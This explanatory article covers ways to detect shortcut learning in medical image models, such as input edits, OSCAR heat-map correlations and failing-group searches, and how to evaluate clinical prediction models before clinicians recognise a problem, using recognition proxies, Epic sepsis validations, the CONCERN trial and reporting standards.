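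Real features are harder to edit. Digitally erasing a drain requires reconstructing the lung behind it, and the network may respond to a smudge or an accidental change to the lung's edge rather than to the missing drain. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* recommends preserving the clinical content and checking how predictions change for patients with and without the disease.

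*DDxBasis* shows how editing images can narrow down the cause of an AUROC gap. Rotated X-ray films often have black corners, and the gap for rotation was 0.046. Filling in most of these corners left the gap at 0.051, so it was explained by something else about the rotated films, which the test didn't identify.

Tarantino, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ISAAC*, compare two sets of edits to guard against the possibility that a model responds to any change at all. Their models predict whether a drug interacts with a protein. The researchers alter parts of the input that should matter according to outside knowledge, then make the same kind of change to an equal number of other parts. If m₁ and m₂ are the median changes in output from the relevant and irrelevant edits, the score is:

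|m₁| ÷ (|m₁| + |m₂|)

For example, changes of 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of 0.75. Models with similar accuracy had substantially different scores. The score relies on outside knowledge to identify the relevant parts correctly. A model that responds strongly to the relevant parts can also score low, because large changes in opposite directions can leave the median near zero.

*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) uses edits to detect shortcuts in models that combine images with text. It estimates how much each prediction relied on the image and how much on the text, and flags unusual cases. At one threshold, it caught every planted image shortcut and 73.8% of planted text shortcuts, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0% of the text shortcuts but raised the false-alarm rate to 4.4% on digits and 6.7% on chest X-rays. These percentages are imprecise because the cases came from pools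 of only 10 to 15 inputs per group. Natural shortcuts may be harder to detect than planted ones.

### Searching for groups on which a model fails

Most of the other tests start with a suspected shortcut. An automated search can help find one by grouping test images that a network represents similarly and identifying the groups with unusually many errors. A person then has to work out what the images in each group have in common. Olesen and colleagues found the heart-monitor cables this way.

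A search for groups of patients on which a model does badly will find some by chance. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for every kind of patient, and a program divides the test set into 100 groups of 50. The model will be right no more than 80% of the time in two or three of those groups. A person who looks at the 50 images in a group may also notice a shared feature that has nothing to do with the errors. The developer therefore has to test the suspected feature on new patients, preferably with an edit or a matched comparison.

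The search can also miss a shortcut that never fails in the test data. If every patient with a collapsed lung in the test data has a chest drain and no other patient does, a model that only detects drains makes no errors, so there is no group with a high error rate to find.

### Why heat maps can mislead

An attribution map, or heat map, colours an image by how much each part seems to contribute to the output. If it highlights a hospital's tag in the corner, it is reasonable to suspect a shortcut. But a map that highlights the chest most strongly doesn't rule one out. A drain used to treat the disease can lie across the lung's edge, so highlighting there could mean that the network had found either the disease or its treatment.

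Some saliency maps depend little on what the network has learned. Tarantino and colleagues cite 2018 experiments by Adebayo and others, in which maps could remain largely unchanged after the researchers randomised the network's parameters. A plausible map is therefore weak evidence that a network makes its predictions for the right reasons.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, add that researchers usually inspect maps one image at a time and assume that people can see the shortcut. But networks can, for example, predict a patient's sex from a brain scan using features that clinicians generally can't identify.

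### Comparing maps across a dataset

Achara and colleagues propose a method called OSCAR that replaces visual inspection with a statistical test. To check whether a disease network uses sex as a shortcut, they compare it with two other networks. One learns to detect the same disease from data balanced by sex, and the other learns to predict sex. The method then has four steps:

1. Divide every test image into the same regions.
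2. For each network, use heat maps to rank the regions of each image by importance.
3. Take each region's median rank over all the test images.
4. Calculate how closely the disease network agrees with the sex network, beyond what the balanced network explains.

The last step is a partial correlation:

ρ = correlation(e_disease, e_sex)

Here, e_disease and e_sex are the parts of the two networks' ranks that can't be predicted from the balanced network's ranks. A value near 1 means the disease network differs from the balanced one by giving more weight to regions that help predict sex.

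The researchers planted very strong shortcuts. In 9,950 of their 10,000 training chest X-rays, the women had fluid around the lung and the men did not, and only 50 broke the pattern. The partial correlations were:

| Target and shortcut | ResNet50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in photographs, gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| Fluid around the lung, sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, sex | 0.89 | not tested |

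When the researchers added more training images that broke the pattern, the correlations fell, as they should if the method detects reliance. Encoding hardly changed, and a simple classifier could still recover sex from the ResNet50 X-ray network with an AUROC of 0.909 after balanced training, compared with 0.924 when the shortcut was strongest.

OSCAR also shows which regions contribute most to the correlation. For hair colour, these included the lower part of the face. For the X-rays, they were spread across the image, perhaps because of the shadow of breast tissue. The researchers warn, though, that such human explanations may not match what networks do.

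To check whether the suspicious regions mattered, they reduced the weight of those regions in the model's predictions. For ResNet50 on hair colour, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 21% to 75%, while shuffled maps left it at 21% on average. On X-rays, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose only from 26% to 30% for ResNet50 and fell from 35% to 33% for InceptionV3. Knowing where a shortcut is seems to help much less when the shortcut is spread across the image.

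OSCAR's evidence is correlational and depends on the quality of the heat maps. The images must also line up well enough for a region to contain roughly the same thing in every image. Drains don't always lie in the same place, so the method might miss a model's reliance on drains that comparing patients with and without them would reveal.

### Why a fall in accuracy does not measure dependence

It is tempting to measure a model's dependence on a shortcut by how much its accuracy falls when the shortcut disappears. But the size of the fall depends on the patients in the test. The table shows the drain-only detector described earlier, with the drains visible and then digitally removed:

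| Test patients | AUROC, drains visible | AUROC, drains removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 patients | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Drains equally common with and without a collapsed lung | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Drains in everyone except patients with a collapsed lung | 0 | 0.5 |

The detector depends completely on drains in all three rows, but removing the drains lowers its AUROC by 0.375, leaves it unchanged or raises it by 0.5, depending on the row. A feature can change every score without changing how well the scores rank patients on average.

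Overlapping information causes another problem. If a record contains both an antibiotic order and a charge for the same antibiotic, a developer can delete either and retrain without losing any accuracy, although deleting both might reduce accuracy a lot. The falls measured one feature at a time therefore don't sum to the fall from removing the features together. When Kim and colleagues subtracted heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together, AUROC fell by 0.026, about 44% less than the sum of the three separate falls.

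Some of the lost accuracy may also have come from legitimate medical evidence. Heart failure caused the largest fall in Kim and colleagues' study, but it can cause fluid around the lungs, so its signs on an X-ray are a good reason to expect that fluid. The fall alone can't show whether the model lost a shortcut or useful evidence.

A developer can measure reliance by how much each patient's score changes after a realistic edit, and harm by the errors among the patients for whom the model is intended. The two can differ because a model that responds strongly to drains makes few extra errors where drains remain informative.

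### Choosing a test

The tests differ in what they require and how they can go wrong:

| Test | What the developer must know | Access needed | Typical false alarm or miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the feature from the network | Which cases have the feature | Internal features | False alarm: the network encodes the feature but doesn't use it |
| Shortcut testing | Which cases have the feature, and a suitable fairness measure | Ability to train many copies | Miss: the shortcut harms all groups equally |
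| Process-only baseline | Which inputs record people's actions | Training data | False alarm: the full model gets its accuracy from other inputs |
| Negative control | A target that the inputs shouldn't reveal | Training data | False alarm: the real model doesn't use the available cues |
| Removing an input and retraining | Which input to remove | Ability to retrain | Miss: another input replaces it |
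| Masking an input | Where the feature is | Ability to run the model on altered cases | False alarm: the model responds to the mask |
| Scoring within groups | Which cases have the feature | Scores | Miss: the feature shifts every score in a group equally |
| Comparing cases where the feature helps and misleads | Which cases have the feature | Scores | False alarm: the disease is easier to see in one group |
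| Matched samples | Which features to match on | Scores | Miss: the shortcut isn't in the records |
| Editing the feature | How to change it realistically | Ability to run the model on edited cases | False alarm: the model responds to traces of the edit |
| Searching for failing groups | The correct answers | Scores, and often internal features | False alarm: a group did badly by chance |
| Comparing heat maps with OSCAR | Which cases have the feature | Internal features, and ability to train two more networks | Miss: the shortcut appears in different places |

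## How to evaluate a model for the moment it is used

Many of the tests in the last section require access to a model's internals or the ability to retrain it. A hospital that buys a product allowing neither can still measure how well it predicts at the moment when staff would act on it. To do this, the hospital needs the model's scores, the times of staff actions, and a clear idea of what the model is for.

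The procedure has seven steps:

1. State who will use the score, at what point in a patient's care, and for which decision. Fix the outcome and how far ahead the model has to predict it.
2. Rebuild each patient's record as it stood at the time of each prediction.
3. Find out which inputs exist only because somebody already suspected the problem.
4. Choose a recognition proxy, the recorded event that will count as the sign of suspicion, before looking at any results.
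5. Score only the predictions made before that event.
6. Repeat the analysis with other plausible proxies.
7. Report discrimination (how well the scores rank patients), calibration and the number of alerts. The uncertainty intervals must allow for the many predictions that come from one patient.

Much of this follows the framework of Yang and colleagues. Before a hospital uses a model, they want it to find out whether the information behind the model's performance exists when staff most need help, and whether anyone has shown that the model still performs well when that information changes or is missing. They present the framework in a viewpoint article with a mathematical appendix. The article analyses no patient data, so it can show why the steps are needed but not how well they work in a hospital.

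### One patient's morning

Suppose a patient is recovering from an operation on the pancreas, which can leak afterwards. Every half hour, a model estimates the risk that staff will record a leak in the next 24 hours. The surgeons want it to send them to the bedside before anyone suspects one. The hours below are invented:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | All measurements are normal |
| 04:00 | A nurse finds the patient restless and starts taking the pulse every hour |
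| 05:45 | The nurse takes the blood sample that every patient on the ward has each morning |
| 06:00 | The pulse has risen three times in a row and the drain fluid is cloudy |
| 07:15 | The blood result appears in the record |
| 07:30 | The model's score crosses the alert threshold |
| 08:30 | A surgeon suspects a leak on the ward round but writes nothing down |
| 09:00 | The surgeon orders a CT scan and a test of the drain fluid |
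| 11:30 | The surgeon writes "suspected leak" in the notes |
| 13:00 | The patient gets the first dose of antibiotics |
| 20:00 | Staff enter the leak in the complications register |

The hospital's database may file the blood result under 05:45, when the nurse took the sample. An evaluator who replays the night using these timestamps would give the model the result at 06:00, and the score might cross the threshold 90 minutes earlier than it could have on the ward. To rebuild the record, the evaluator therefore needs to know when each result became visible to staff.

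The hourly pulse readings reflect suspicion, so a model that counts them would be responding to the nurse's worry. The morning blood test doesn't, since everyone has one. Evaluators often can't tell from the record which kind of input they are looking at. Yang and colleagues construct two cases with identical data. In one, doctors order a test because they are worried. In the other, a routine process orders it whenever the patient's condition changes. The same model uses the test order the same way in both cases, so the evaluator has to consult the staff or the ward's written protocols.

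### The choice of proxy changes the lead

Yang and colleagues sort recognition proxies into four kinds. In the example, each gives the 07:30 alert a different lead:

| Proxy | In the example | Lead | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic step | CT order, 09:00 | 1.5 hours | Clear timestamp | May be routine screening |
| Written suspicion | Note, 11:30 | 4 hours | Closest to the act of recognition | Often late or missing, and hard to extract from text |
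| Treatment | Antibiotics, 13:00 | 5.5 hours | Well defined | Follows a decision already made |
| Documentation | Register, 20:00 | 12.5 hours | Standardised and easy to extract | Can lag by days |

The surgeon actually became suspicious at 08:30, one hour after the alert, but nobody could calculate that lead from the record. A result based on a proxy shows only that the alert came before the proxy. Choosing the proxy in advance at least stops a developer from trying all four and publishing only the one that gives a lead of 12.5 hours.

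The lead over the recorded event splits into two parts. With t_AI for the time of the alert, t_r for the proxy and t_E for the recorded event:

t_E − t_AI = (t_r − t_AI) + (t_E − t_r)

With the CT order as the proxy, the apparent lead of 12.5 hours is made up of 1.5 hours plus 11 hours from the hospital's own delay. If staff filled in the register a day later, the apparent lead would grow to 36.5 hours with no change in the model.

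Wong and colleagues validated Epic's second sepsis model in four health systems and measured how far its alerts preceded both the sepsis criteria and clinicians' first orders. In Oregon, the median correct alert came 10.3 hours before the patient met the sepsis criteria but only 3.4 hours before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. For about a quarter of those correct alerts, the lead over the first order was zero to the nearest tenth of an hour. At Michigan, the two medians were 7.3 and 7.1 hours, so the choice of reference point made almost no difference.

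### Scoring what is left

With the CT order as the proxy, the evaluator keeps this patient's scores up to 08:30. The same rule has to apply to patients who had a CT scan but no leak. Otherwise, they contribute scores from a longer part of their stay, which is how unequal observation distorted some of the sepsis results.

The evaluator also has to decide how soon the outcome must follow a score for the score to count as correct. At Emory, one of the four systems, Wong and colleagues assessed the same individual scores over three periods. The AUROC was 0.86 for sepsis within 4 hours, 0.84 within 12 hours and 0.76 for the rest of the stay. Positive predictive value rose from 4% to 5% to 14% over the same periods. A vendor could therefore truthfully quote an AUROC of 0.86 and a positive predictive value of 14%, even though the two figures come from different periods.

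Calibration can be measured only for a score that is meant as a probability. Tuttle and colleagues point out that Epic's sepsis score isn't, so a score of 25 doesn't mean a 25% risk. Before measuring calibration, a hospital would have to work out from its own records how often sepsis follows each score.

Yang and colleagues ask evaluators to report the number of false alerts per unit of patient time and how they were counted. If 40 patients on a ward produce 10 false alerts a day, that is one per patient every four days. The rate would be lower if the evaluator ignored repeat alerts for the same patient.

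Confidence intervals are easy to get wrong because a patient's successive scores tend to be similar. Suppose an evaluator has 100 predictions for each of 1,000 patients and wants to know what share of predictions trigger an alert. If predictions for the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, all 100,000 carry about as much information as 100,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 1,980 independent ones. An interval calculated as if all the predictions were independent would be about seven times too narrow. A common solution is to draw patients at random with replacement, keep every prediction for each patient drawn, and recalculate the result, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times.

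Wong and colleagues used 1,000 such resamples but don't specify in their methods section whether they drew patients or single predictions. At Michigan, the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.83 with one result per hospital visit and 0.75 to 0.76 with every prediction counted. The number of patients was the same in both analyses, so the second interval may be narrower because repeated scores were treated as separate evidence.

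### Why the fall is not the clinicians' share

When a model does worse on earlier predictions, clinicians' judgment may not explain the whole difference, because the cut-off also changes which patients are in the test.

Suppose a model uses only vital signs, which nurses take from everyone on a fixed schedule. Of 2,000 patients, 200 have the condition. Half of these are so obviously ill that a doctor orders tests on arrival, before the first score. The model flags 90% of the obvious cases, 50% of the others, and 10% of patients without the condition. Doctors also order tests on arrival for 200 patients who don't have it. The results are:

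| | All patients | Patients with a score before the first order |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,000 | 1,700 |
| Share with the condition | 10% | 5.9% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 44% | 24% |

Sensitivity falls by 20 percentage points even though the model uses no features that depend on suspicion. The cut-off removes the easy cases and leaves a group in which the condition is rarer. For the same 100 subtle cases, sensitivity is 50% with or without the cut-off.

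Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing similar patients over similar periods where possible, and they warn against attributing the difference to clinical judgment. The lower figures are still the right ones for a hospital that wants help before the first order. An evaluator who wants to know why they are lower needs the tests on the model itself, because the table doesn't show the reason.

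### Orders without suspicion, and suspicion without orders

Some hospitals measure lactate in everyone who arrives with a fever. If the evaluator uses lactate as the proxy at such a hospital, the cut-off falls at the patient's arrival and removes almost every prediction. The model then looks useless, or the evaluator has nothing to score. The evaluator has to exclude routine orders from the proxy, which again requires knowing local protocols.

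Some patients have no proxy for when clinicians first suspected sepsis. Dropping them from the test would be a mistake, because perhaps nobody suspected it and a warning might have helped these patients most. Wong and colleagues used the time a patient met the sepsis criteria if no order came before it. This keeps such patients in the test but assumes that no order means no suspicion.

Every cut-off misses some earlier suspicion. In the example, the nurse was worried from 04:00, five hours before the CT order. Every score from 04:30 onwards may reflect that worry, but the evaluation would still count them as made before recognition. An earlier proxy helps only if somebody recorded one.

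### When the change became recognisable

A vendor might claim that its model not only forecasts well but also detects a change already visible in the patient before clinicians do. To test this, an evaluator has to know when the change became recognisable, and can't get that time from the recorded leak at 20:00. The evaluator also can't define the change as something clinicians haven't noticed yet, because the model would then be ahead of them by definition.

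Yang and colleagues propose an independent reference. The evaluator decides beforehand what counts as a departure from normal recovery, given clinical standards, the patient's own baseline and the stage of care. Reviewers then judge the record at fixed times, such as every four hours. Each time, they see only the information available by then, without the model's scores, the later treatment or the outcome. They also review patients who never had a complication, and they count departures that later resolve by themselves.

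If reviewers find no departure at 02:00 and a clear one at 06:00, the change became recognisable at some point in those four hours, whether or not anyone recognised it. The record can't show when the leak itself began.

The framework has three tests:

1. *Is the reference sound?* Reviewers must work from criteria fixed in advance and be unable to use hindsight. One way is to show them the record in order and lock each judgment before they see more. The evaluator reports how often they disagreed. Agreement shows only that the judgments are repeatable, so the criteria also need a clinical justification.
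2. *Does the model recognise the departure?* The evaluator measures discrimination, calibration and false alerts against the reviewers' judgments instead of the recorded complication.
3. *Does it do so before clinicians?* For departures that clinicians later recognised, the evaluator reports how often the model's first alert came before the proxy, and by how long.

The second test needs its own labels because a model's forecast of a complication doesn't give the chance that something is wrong now. Yang and colleagues use an example with two groups of patients, in which 30% and 70% go on to have the complication. If the complication follows every departure and occurs in no other patients, then 30% of the first group and 70% of the second have a departure now. If it follows 80% of departures and also occurs in 20% of patients without one, the same recorded complications mean that 17% and 83%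 have a departure now.

For the third test, the patient's alert could fall into one of four periods:

| First alert | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| By 02:00 | A forecast of a change that was not yet recognisable |
| After 02:00 and up to 06:00 | Unclear whether the alert or the change came first |
| After 06:00 and before 09:00 | Recognition of the change before the surgeon's order |
| From 09:00 | No evidence of being ahead of the surgeon |

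The alert at 07:30 counts as recognition and came 1.5 hours before the order. But timing means little without a count of false alerts, because a model that flagged every patient on arrival would always be ahead of the surgeon.

The reference is not fully independent of clinicians either. The reviewers at 06:00 could see the rising pulse partly because a worried nurse kept measuring it, a limitation that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Expert review is also expensive, so they allow validated rules or manual review of a sample chosen in advance. They don't require it for a model that only claims to predict a later outcome. That seems sensible, since most hospitals would struggle to complete even the seven basic steps.

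### Do the usual checks leave the two questions open?

Yang and colleagues claim that leakage checks, overall performance and external validation do not address their two questions. They are right about leakage checks, because everything the model used at 07:30, including the nurse's extra readings, was visible then.

This also holds for overall performance, as an extreme case shows. Doctors correctly suspect every patient who will have the disease and order a test. An hour later, the model reads the order and sends an alert. Its AUROC is 1, and its alerts may come many hours before the disease is recorded, but they always come an hour after the doctors order the test.

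The claim is too broad for external validation, which tests a model on patients from outside its development data. The studies that cut off Epic's predictions at the first order were external validations, and they addressed the first question directly. Testing at a hospital with different test-ordering habits provides evidence on the second, and the framework requires validation at the hospital that will use the model. A single AUROC calculated from all predictions at another hospital does leave both questions open if staff there order tests in the same way. The objection is to how people usually carry out external validation.

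### Running the model silently

In silent running, the model runs on live data but staff don't see its scores, so its alerts can't prompt the orders used as proxies. The evaluator also learns which data arrive late or not at all. This is hard to reconstruct from an archive.

The silent scores that Tuttle and colleagues studied are an example. At the threshold that Epic recommended for a first evaluation, its second sepsis model flagged 650 of 1,049 hospitalizations with sepsis, a sensitivity of 62%. The researchers excluded another 119 in which the first score came only at the onset of sepsis. This is reasonable for measuring the quality of the scores, but no warning was possible for those patients. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity to 56%.

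The scores also showed when staff would have to deal with alerts. In the first two hours of a stay, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Before switching the alerts on, a hospital could use these figures to decide whether its emergency department can handle them. Running the model silently can't show how staff would respond to the alerts.

### Testing at a hospital with other habits

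In the four-system study, every site had already trained Epic's model on its own records, but the score threshold for detecting 60% of septic patients still ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, with 29 in Oregon and 35 at MetroHealth. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more septic patients than Emory did.

Yang and colleagues show how differences in clinicians' judgment alone could make a model fail. Suppose half the patients have a condition, and doctors order a test when they suspect it. One group of doctors is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. A model trained equally on both learns that an order means a 75% risk:

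| | More accurate doctors | Less accurate doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with an order | 50% | 50% |
| Model's risk when there is an order | 75% | 75% |
| True risk when there is an order | 90% | 60% |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 60% |

The model does worst where doctors most need help. A hospital that monitored only how often staff order the test would see no difference, because they still order it as often, even though an order is now less informative.

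A model that performs well at one new hospital may still fail at the next. Lasko and colleagues describe a common pattern in which developers restore performance at a second site by adding its data, but the model then does little better than chance at a third. Poor results can also have causes other than habits. For example, if two hospitals use different codes for the same laboratory test, the model may fail to find its inputs.

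### Randomised trials

A randomised trial can show whether patients do better when staff have the score, which measures of accuracy and timing cannot. The most relevant example is CONCERN, a warning system that deliberately uses clinicians' worry. According to a CU Anschutz article on the system, nurses who are concerned about a patient change how they measure the patient. CONCERN looks for these changes in what nurses record, including how often and when they assess someone. It produces a new risk score every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

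Rossetti, Dykes and others tested the system in a cluster-randomised trial, published in April 2025. The trial covered 60,893 hospital encounters, according to Liu's summary for the website JournalFeed. Care teams with the system saw each patient marked green, yellow or red. Their patients' risk of dying in hospital at any given moment was 35.6% lower than that of patients whose teams did not have it. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) also reports that hospital stays were more than half a day shorter on average and the risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower.

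A 35.6% relative fall in deaths doesn't show how many lives the system saved, because that depends on how many patients would otherwise have died. If 2% would have died, the system saved about seven lives per 1,000 patients, but if 0.5% would have died, it saved about two. The trial tested the score, display and staff response together, so the result can't be credited to the model's predictions alone.

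CONCERN depends on a nurse having noticed something, so it would be a poor example of a model that notices what nobody has noticed. It can still be useful because it passes the nurse's worry on to people who can act on it. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which makes the case for such models, explains that nurses document their concerns throughout the record but colleagues rarely read these notes. The trial is good evidence that a process feature can be a legitimate input when developers are open about what it represents and test the model in that role.

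### What reporting standards require

TRIPOD+AI is a guideline on what researchers should report about a prediction model, and the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) explains its items. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, provide a companion tool with 34 questions for judging the quality of such models and studies. They cover some of the steps:

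| Matter | TRIPOD+AI | PROBAST+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moment of use | Describe the users, the decision and the point in the care pathway | Judge whether the timing of the inputs fits the intended use |
| Availability of inputs | Report when each was measured, which should be no later than the time of use | Were the inputs available when the model was meant to run? |
| Overlap of inputs and outcome | In some cases, confirm that no input defines the outcome or stands in for it | Did assessors determine the outcome without using the inputs? |
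| Later treatment | Report treatment that could change the outcome | No separate question |
| Performance | Report at least discrimination and calibration | Was the evaluation appropriate, for example in calibration, discrimination and net benefit? |
| Several records per person | Keep them on one side of the split between training and test data | Did the developers avoid leakage when splitting the data? |

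Neither requires researchers to choose a recognition proxy or to report performance before it, though Wong and colleagues, who followed TRIPOD+AI, did both.

The question about whether inputs are available at the intended time of use comes closest. If a vendor sells a model as a warning before anyone suspects a leak, the answer should be no, because the CT order isn't available then. An assessor who only compares timestamps would answer yes, because the order was in the record when the model ran. The term "leakage" can also mislead. Moons and colleagues use it for development data that end up in the evaluation, so a study that avoided leakage in that sense may still have used discharge codes.

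Both documents are guidance, not law. Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in health care as largely unregulated. They suggest that regulators use their tool to review software submitted as a medical device, but this proposal doesn't oblige manufacturers to do anything. A hospital that wants to know how a model performs before clinicians suspect a problem should ask the vendor for that figure and the proxy it relies on.
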